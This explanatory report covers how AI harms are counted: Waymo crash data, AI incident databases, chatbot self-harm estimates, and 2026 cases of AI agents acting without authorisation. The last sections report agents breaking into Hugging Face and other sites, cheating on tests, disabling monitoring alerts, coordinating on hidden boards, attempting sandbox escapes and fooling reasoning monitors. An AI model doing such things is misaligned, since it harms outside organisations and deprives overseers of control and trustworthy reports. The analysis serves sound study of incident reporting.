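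A single correction for the whole country is imprecise. Drivers in San Francisco may report a different share of their crashes than drivers in Phoenix do, and people may report a collision with a cyclist more often than one between two cars. If the police already know of nearly all crashes that injure cyclists, 74% is closer to the truth than 82%.

Waymo employees wrote the study, and the company supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's files, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage because NHTSA does not collect it. If Waymo overstated its mileage by 10%, its crash rate would look about 9% lower than it was, which is too small a difference to explain the reductions the study reports.

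Insurance claims offer a partly independent check, because the person who suffered the damage usually makes the claim. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo does not decide whether another driver makes a claim, so the agreement between the two studies makes it unlikely that missing crash reports account for the company's low injury rate.

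Deaths are the hardest events to hide, but they are too rare for a quick comparison. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to travel without a death to show that its fatality rate was below the human one. The rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of none in *m* miles at that rate is e^(−1.09*m* ÷ 100,000,000). This chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, nearly five times the distance in Waymo's 2025 study.

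## AI incident databases built from news and company statements

Most AI products have no public reporting rule like NHTSA's for crashes, so people who want to count the harm from chatbots, deepfakes or hiring software rely mainly on the news. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors maintain, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs largely with software. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

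### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a story to the AIID through a web form. The database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some also search for articles or set up keyword alerts.

Editors then decide whether the story describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, actual harm or a near miss, and at least one adequate source. General warnings, routine outages and errors confined to testing normally do not qualify. Editors file reports of risks that have not yet led to an event as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of these issues in the review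 queue. Editors record what sources allege and do not investigate whether it is true.

A near miss counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. Editors can record an incident when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but they usually record nothing when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The count therefore leaves out most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked.

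When a later article, lawsuit or regulator's finding concerns an event already in the database, editors add it to the existing entry. They may also record a coordinated campaign as a single incident, however many posts or images it involved. One entry can therefore represent one victim or thousands. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, uses the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately, and nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended.

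The OECD monitor starts with articles that a news intelligence platform has grouped by event. A language model then classifies each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the system processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may count an article published a week after the first reports as a new incident. The monitor also picks up articles that discuss a trend or combine several cases.

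The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents, 1,600 so far, from the AIID rather than collecting its own. It uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause and severity. The project's staff have spot-checked the classifications but have not completed a systematic validation.

Agreement between these sources is weak confirmation because the tracker can contain only incidents that the AIID already has, and the AIID and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same news stories. A capture-recapture estimate of the total number of incidents from those two lists is therefore likely to be too low.

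### What the rising counts reflect

The AIID's yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index survey, reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% on 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reported 362 for 2025, up another 55%.

The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. That average is nearly as many incidents as the AIID recorded in all of 2025. That January, governments were reacting to sexualised images of real people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors not to create an entry for every image, so an episode like this might add only one or a few incidents to the AIID's count. Weeks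 of news coverage could add many to the OECD monitor's count, though it is unclear how much of the January peak came from this.

Both Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warn that the AIID continues to revise its totals for past years. The 2026 edition of Stanford's index still gives 233 incidents for 2024, the figure first published in 2025. If Stanford's researchers took the 2024 and 2025 totals equally soon after each year ended, the database had about the same time to add late entries for both, and the comparison is reasonably fair. Comparing the 2025 total of 362 with an updated total for 2024 would probably understate the growth.

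The increase is too large to be chance, but Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that it partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He added that journalists cover only some incidents, and contributors submit only some of the resulting stories to the database.

A survey by Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey is a partial check on these databases because it does not depend on journalists. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. This suggests that affected organisations were having more incidents, or noticing more of them. But the comparison covers a small part of the sample, and each organisation decided for itself what had happened.

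### How the counts could fall

A few submitters supply most of the AIID's incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Seven submitters had supplied just over 70% of them, with all anonymous submitters counted as one. One of the seven, Atherton, had supplied 23%. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the top submitters were current or former editors of the database, and that most other submitters had sent in only one report.

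If one person had stopped submitting and 23% of the incidents for 2025 had been missing as a result, the total would have been about 279 instead of 362. If 70% had been missing, it would have been about 109, below the total of roughly 149 for 2023. These figures are only an illustration, because other people would probably have submitted some of the same stories. The count also depends on how many submissions editors can review. If they can process 400 incidents a year and qualifying stories rise from 400 to 600, the count stays at 400 and a backlog builds up. Atherton and McGregor list editors' capacity among the things that determine what the database covers.

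Journalists may also lose interest in a type of harm once it becomes familiar. The first wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition is more newsworthy than the fiftieth. Atherton warned in Booth's article against letting present harms become "part of the background noise". In the MIT tracker's classification, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination both fell in 2025, while the overall count rose. Those harms may have become rarer, or newspapers may have covered chatbots and scams instead, and there is no way to tell which from the database.

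Waning interest would lower the OECD monitor's count because fewer events would receive any coverage, and those that did would have fewer follow-up stories that the software could miscount as new incidents.

A change in who contributes data can also make a count fall. Mengesha and colleagues examined financial-sector data breaches in an annual report in which the telecommunications company Verizon combines data from investigators, insurers, police and others. Recorded breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 in the following year. But breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300, most of them at organisations of unknown size. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and changes in Verizon's contributors, not to fewer attacks.

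Counts for individual companies are especially unreliable. According to Booth, more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, often because nobody knew which tool a scammer had used. Companies rarely provide the missing information. In 2023 the AIID began tagging official responses from developers and the organisations using their systems, and Richards and colleagues found one for only 5.8% of new incidents. A company's total may fall because journalists have become less able to identify its products. Incidents inside a company's own systems, such as many of the unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026, are the least likely to reach the news without the company's help.

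### Chatbots and self-harm: the recorded cases

After several people who had confided in chatbots died by suicide, Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish whether chatbots were getting better or worse at handling such conversations. They asked how many times each year a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in a conversation where a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

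In the first step, a language model searched the AI Incident Database (AIID). It found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and gave them a harm count of two. For 2025 it found 12, with a harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025. Taken literally, these counts mean that harm increased at least 5,000-fold.

Six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful responses. The other three were composites, which described a general pattern instead of one event. One was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Another was a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The third was an assessment of chatbot characters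 apparently designed to promote harms including suicide.

Mengesha and colleagues attribute the jump to the OpenAI statement and the assessment of chatbot characters. Judging by the round numbers, these two entries together added about 10,000 to 110,000 to the harm count, while the other ten added about 14 to 25. More than 99% of the count therefore came from two documents. Without comparable documents about 2026, the count could fall by more than 99% even if chatbots behave no better.

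The OpenAI statement counted users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Those users had not necessarily received a harmful reply, so the harm count is not a reliable minimum. Editors who read Atherton and McGregor's guide strictly would probably have filed the composites, and perhaps the safety tests, as issues, leaving only six incidents.

The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and composites, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The table shows both trends alongside their separate estimate of all such conversations, reported or not.

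| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, harm count | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | ×5,000 to ×55,000 |
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | ×6 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | ×3 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | ×10 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | ×3 |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |

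Individual cases tripled in both databases, as did the estimated number of relevant conversations. If journalists found the same share of cases each year, the risk per conversation did not change. But the counts are so small that even the rise from two cases to six could easily be chance, and lawsuits and news coverage had given journalists more reason to look for such cases in 2025.

### Estimating the rate from OpenAI's figures

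To estimate the conversations that never reached the news, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied three quantities for each month:

**conversations with an undesired response = weekly US chatbot users, added up over the month × share having a relevant conversation × share of undesired responses**

The estimate of weekly US chatbot users is based on ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States. ChatGPT received roughly 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main AI services, so scaling up its US users to cover all chatbots gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

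The other two quantities came from an October 2025 post by OpenAI. The company stated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and it compared how often successive models gave undesired responses. From this comparison, Mengesha and colleagues inferred that about 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

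For 2024, the calculation gives 2.4 million conversations with an undesired response out of 4 million, or 60%. For 2025 it gives 4 million out of 12 million, or 33%. The rate per conversation therefore fell to about 0.55 of its former value, even though the number of undesired responses rose by two thirds. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7.)

OpenAI's 0.15% share scales both the number of undesired responses and the number of relevant conversations, so it doesn't change the rate. If the true share were 0.3% in both years, both numbers would double. The user numbers affect the rate only by giving more weight to the later months of 2025. The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's comparison of its own models.

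OpenAI chose what to test, how to define an undesired response and when to publish the results. It may well have measured its models honestly, and its training may have improved their responses to people in distress. It tested the models on what it called "challenging self harm and suicide conversations". If ordinary conversations are easier to handle, 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high, although the direction of the trend could still be right. OpenAI also gave no figures for models older than GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, so the rate for the first months of that year is a guess.

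Applying OpenAI's figures to other companies adds more uncertainty. By May 2026 Google had not published the share of users who had such conversations with Gemini, the second most used chatbot. The calculation applies ChatGPT's improvement to every other chatbot, whether or not its maker changed anything. If only ChatGPT had improved and the others had stayed at 60%, the overall rate for 2025 would have been roughly 43%, or about 0.7 of the 2024 rate. Character.AI is a particular concern because it is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the widely reported suicides.

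Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising but harm per exposure is not, and rate their confidence as medium. They assign weights of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating", which means that harm per exposure is rising too.

These weights assume that the estimates of undesired responses could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the estimates of relevant conversations by a factor of 1.5. Both factors are rough judgements, so the decimal places mean little. The classifier also treats errors in the two kinds of estimate as independent, although both depend on the same user numbers. An error in those numbers would largely cancel out of the rate, so treating the errors as independent overstates the uncertainty in the rate. But the method does not test whether other companies improved less than OpenAI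 did.

### Lower bounds, examples and the occasional rate

News databases are better at showing that a harm happens than at showing how often. If the reporting is sound, one documented case proves that a chatbot can encourage a suicidal user. The attached articles also show who was harmed and how companies and courts reacted, and Richards and colleagues recommend using the AIID to study these things. They accept earlier criticism that news reports usually contain too little technical detail to explain why a system failed.

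A count of distinct, well-supported cases also gives a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That may be true for all harm from AI, but duplicates can still inflate the number of documented cases. The OECD monitor, for example, has 77 entries for three cases. Even a correct minimum may be of little use for measuring a trend, because six known cases are compatible with a total of ten or of millions.

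Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of what the database misses. Mengesha and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard with self-driving cars, where they use NHTSA's crash reports instead of news. They count 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and they give "mitigating" a weight of 91%. But the mileage comes from an industry association and Waymo's announcements, and some of the fall may be due to NHTSA narrowing its reporting rules in June 2025.

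## Unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026: what developers found and disclosed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or software for running code. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems or taken other unrequested actions there, mostly during training and tests. Developers keep a transcript of each agent's steps, but an affected organisation sees only the activity on its own systems and may not realise that an AI agent caused it. The public count of such incidents therefore depends heavily on whether developers search their transcripts and publish what they find.

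### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies describe the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test.

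Hugging Face's security team detected, contained and disclosed the activity, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. OpenAI published its own account on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

OpenAI then let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, examine its records. Two METR staff members and a contractor spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, coordinating it on an unauthorised message board. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had not removed anything important to METR's conclusions.

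The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. But researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go beyond the stolen credential described in OpenAI's August report (*OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times).

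### What Anthropic found when it looked back

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed break-ins at three real organisations. The instructions had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the tests had given them access.

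The security firm Irregular built these tests. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm explains that its engineers invented a company name for one test and discovered only later that it matched a real domain. Irregular's tests also led models from OpenAI and Meta to attack real systems, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

Anthropic later said that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which it noticed in August while assembling files for METR, and that it had then found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

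That is fairly good evidence that few similar break-ins remain in those transcripts, although Anthropic used its own model as the reviewer. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anyone using its statements to classify the incidents by cause would have had to change the cause from the test setup to the models. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially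 for eight weeks, and can examine transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

### Cases that others published first

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the same security exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Agents had acted against real people or organisations outside the test 19 times, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

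On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating through a dormant German wiki. They found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

OpenAI already knew about this event, but it fell below the company's own threshold for disclosure. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared and that the activity did not amount to a security incident.

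Within days, researchers had identified at least 12 more affected websites, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository, only after third parties had reported it.

Some of the best independent evidence came from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats and keeps public records of the scans. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents had used the service to get round limits on their internet access since at least 6 March. On three occasions in May and June, agents tried to hack providers of public data when they could not get the data by ordinary means. The targets were a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the website Data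 USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers found no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but private scans would not appear in the records.

On 23 September, the day they published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, including a Medicare portal. The activity dated from June, but the government learned of it only in September.

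### Disclosures from September to November

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Examples include models hiding mistakes from users and uploading files to the public internet. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one case to October 2025, another to April 2026 and a third to August.

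On 25 September OpenAI added that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI did not consider any of these actions breaches. OpenAI disclosed another case more quickly. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access, and OpenAI stopped the training run and made the case public within five days.

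Anthropic meanwhile widened its search to less serious events and published more cases on 9 October. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. The State Department said Anthropic's models had sent it 20 incomplete visa applications. Another model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

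Later that month, Anthropic confirmed to Axios that Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect vote totals in Georgia without being told to. The company had informed the state and the White House three weeks earlier. According to a source cited in The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*, White House officials urged the state to disclose the case, but the state did not.

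OpenAI reported in October that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts from a system that monitors its models for misbehaviour. Nobody outside the company was affected, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). But the case matters for incident counts because the agents themselves could make incidents less likely to be reported.

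In the last case, Trajectory Labs, a small organisation that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a small research organisation, probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch AI's staff. Both organisations published reports on 13 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events and says that no private data was accessed.

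### Who found the cases

The table lists the cases roughly in the order in which they began. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Case | When it happened | When someone found it | When it became public | How it surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, six misalignment reports | October 2025 to August | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI, after criticism over the wiki |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | September | Search of old transcripts |
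| Anthropic, first three break-ins | From April | July | 30 July | Search of old transcripts |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June | Unclear | By 16 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August (year disputed) | Late September | 9 October | Search of old transcripts |
| OpenAI, German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Before September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
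| Hacking attempts on two US data providers | 25 to 28 May | September | 23 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI, Australian government sites | June | By September | 23 September | Affected government |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | July | July | Affected company |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Search of old transcripts |
| AISI test, models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By late August | Government evaluator |
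| OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI, other security tests | Unclear | Unclear | July to August | Developers |
| OpenAI, US government sites | Summer | Unclear | 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, internet restrictions | 20 September | September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Georgia vote totals | Unclear | By early October | 25 October | Press |
| OpenAI, monitoring alerts | Unclear | Unclear | By 21 October | OpenAI |
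| Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI website | October | October | 13 November | Tester and affected organisation |

Of the 17 entries, four came from searches of old transcripts, three from outside researchers, and two from announcements by affected parties. One came from a government evaluator, one from the press, and one jointly from a tester and the affected organisation. Developers disclosed the other five. The 20 September case is the clearest example of a developer catching an agent quickly. These proportions depend on how the cases are grouped. Splitting OpenAI's six reports into separate entries would raise the number disclosed by developers from five to ten.

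Of the break-ins at outside organisations whose discoverer is known, the developer's live monitoring found none first. That is a poor result, but the table somewhat understates the success of live monitoring, because when a monitor stops an agent before it reaches anyone else, the developer has no outside party to notify and may never publish the case.

### How reporting delay makes recent months look safer

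The false tip in Philadelphia took 83 days to become public. Anthropic found it 72 days after the model sent it, told the police nine days later and published its report two days after that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes when an event happens, when it is detected and when those affected are notified. Most of the delay in this case came before detection, so a deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened it by at most 11 days.

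The date of the visa form submissions is uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) says a model submitted 19 of the forms in August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives August 2026. Anthropic therefore took either about 13 months or less than two months to find them.

The grid below arranges 15 cases by the month each began and the month it became public. It includes three of OpenAI's six reports, counts the two US data providers separately and uses only the visa form from May. It leaves out cases without a clear month, including Anthropic's first three break-ins.

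| Event began | Public in July or August | Public in September | Public in October | Public in November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| January 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| April | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| May | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| June | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| July | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| August | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| September | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| October | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
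| Total | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

The decline after May in the right-hand column may reflect delays in disclosure rather than safer agents. Five cases began in May, and none of them was public by the end of August. By late November, the cases that began in August had had no more time than that to become public.

A fairer comparison gives cases from each month the same time to surface. Three months after each month ended, the grid would have contained no cases from May, one from June, three from July and one from August, so the fall since May disappears. This comparison still assumes that the usual delay before a case surfaced stayed the same. That delay probably shortened, because after the Hugging Face breach developers began searching old transcripts and outsiders began searching public logs. A case from July would therefore have been more likely to surface within three months than a case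 from May.

Sorting the cases by disclosure month instead creates a false spike, like the one Tesla's late crash reports could cause. Ten of the 15 cases became public in September, but only one of those ten happened that month. Anthropic's July search added three break-ins to the count on one day, although they had happened from April onwards.

### A few incidents or tens of thousands

In late September Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the short list above unless the two counts use different units. Five of the cases illustrate how much the unit matters:

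| Case | Incidents, as usually described | Runs or agents | Individual actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1 | About 700 agents | About 17,600 |
| Anthropic's break-ins | 4 | 7 runs | Not counted here |
| AISI test | 1 | 10 runs | 19 |
| German wiki | 1 | Unclear | About 17,000 posts |
| Visa forms | 1 | Unclear | 20 forms |

These cases can be counted as eight incidents or as more than 34,000 actions. Four of Anthropic's seven runs attacked the same company, and Anthropic counted them as one incident. Irregular published no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted by Blaze Media, accused Irregular of wording its report so that several compromises sounded like one.

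Axios's figure also includes deliberate tests. Mother Jones, relaying the story, says the companies encourage such behaviour to study it, and that sources knew of no tangible harm from most of the results. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* says the incidents occurred in both tests and real-world settings. Neither account gives the number in each group. Until the companies publish that breakdown, readers cannot tell from the figure how many times agents have affected outsiders.

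A low rate of incidents can also produce a large count at this scale. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its sandbox, a closed environment for running code, in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, 1.3 million runs would produce about 20,000 attempts. Scripps News reports that about 30,000 agents are working inside Anthropic at any given time, so there are many opportunities for unauthorized actions there.

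A change of definition could also raise the count. According to Hoefer, voluntary federal guidance published in October defines a *control incident* as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The disabled alerts at OpenAI would probably qualify under this definition, but not under one that requires harm to a third party.

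### Rates from tests

AISI reported the total number of runs, which most disclosures omit. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, chance alone would leave a range of about 4.5% to 14%. The true uncertainty is wider because the runs were not fully independent, since agents in later runs found and reused account credentials that one agent had left behind.

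The average also combines models that behaved very differently. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. Mythos 5 was therefore responsible for eight or nine of the 10 runs. If AISI divided the 122 runs evenly among the seven models, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in about half of its runs.

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a much lower rate than AISI's one in 12. But many of Anthropic's runs probably had no working internet connection, while AISI deliberately provided one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* lists other features of AISI's test that could have raised the rate. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block malicious activity, its instructions did not forbid using the open internet, and the tasks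 were almost impossible to complete.

To turn a test rate into an estimate for ordinary use, an analyst would need at least two more quantities:

**rate in use = share of runs that resemble the test × rate in the test × share that safeguards fail to stop**

If one run in 10,000 resembles AISI's test and safeguards stop 90% of the harmful actions, the estimate is about 0.8 per million runs. If one run in 100 resembles the test and safeguards stop only half, the estimate is 410 per million, about 500 times higher. Only the developer is likely to have the data to choose between these assumptions.

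Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the safeguards on its released Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The hacking attempts that Cable and colleagues found are a reason for caution, because those agents were doing ordinary data retrieval, and an estimate based only on security tests would miss such cases.

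#### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the model suspects it is being tested. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes research in which models behaved as their developers wanted during testing but differently in deployment. Testing such models would understate the danger. Testing could also overstate the danger, because a model may attack targets more readily if it believes they are imaginary.

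Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world.

A model's own explanation is not proof of what it believed. During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but usually kept going, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI has also said it cannot be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

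### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

OpenAI introduced its disclosure procedure with the six reports of 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish it.

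OpenAI places each case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable.

These targets may speed up disclosure once someone has flagged a case, but they don't affect how long flagging takes. They could also distort the severity check used in earlier sections. If simple cases come out within two or three weeks and serious ones take months, the most recent disclosures will look mild even if agents have not become less dangerous.

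OpenAI's disclosure procedure is voluntary, and its own staff decide what qualifies. OpenAI warned that its first six reports were not a comprehensive account and did not show how often misalignment occurs, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

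The procedure also relies on employees being willing to flag cases. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The reason is still disputed, but the effect on reporting depends on what the remaining staff believe. Jasmine Wang, another of the three, said they would conclude that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outsiders could be next.

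### Should companies suffer for disclosing?

Some commentators think the public should welcome these disclosures even when they are alarming. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls the misalignment reports "good things" while arguing that they reveal deep problems. Anthropic found the visa forms and the false tip in its October disclosure because it had chosen to search for less serious cases. Judging developers by the number of cases they disclose would penalise that choice.

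Hoefer adds that a candid report of what failed, and of what engineers knew and when, is as useful to someone suing the company as it is for preventing the next incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that making reports easier to file and setting common standards for what counts as an incident would help.

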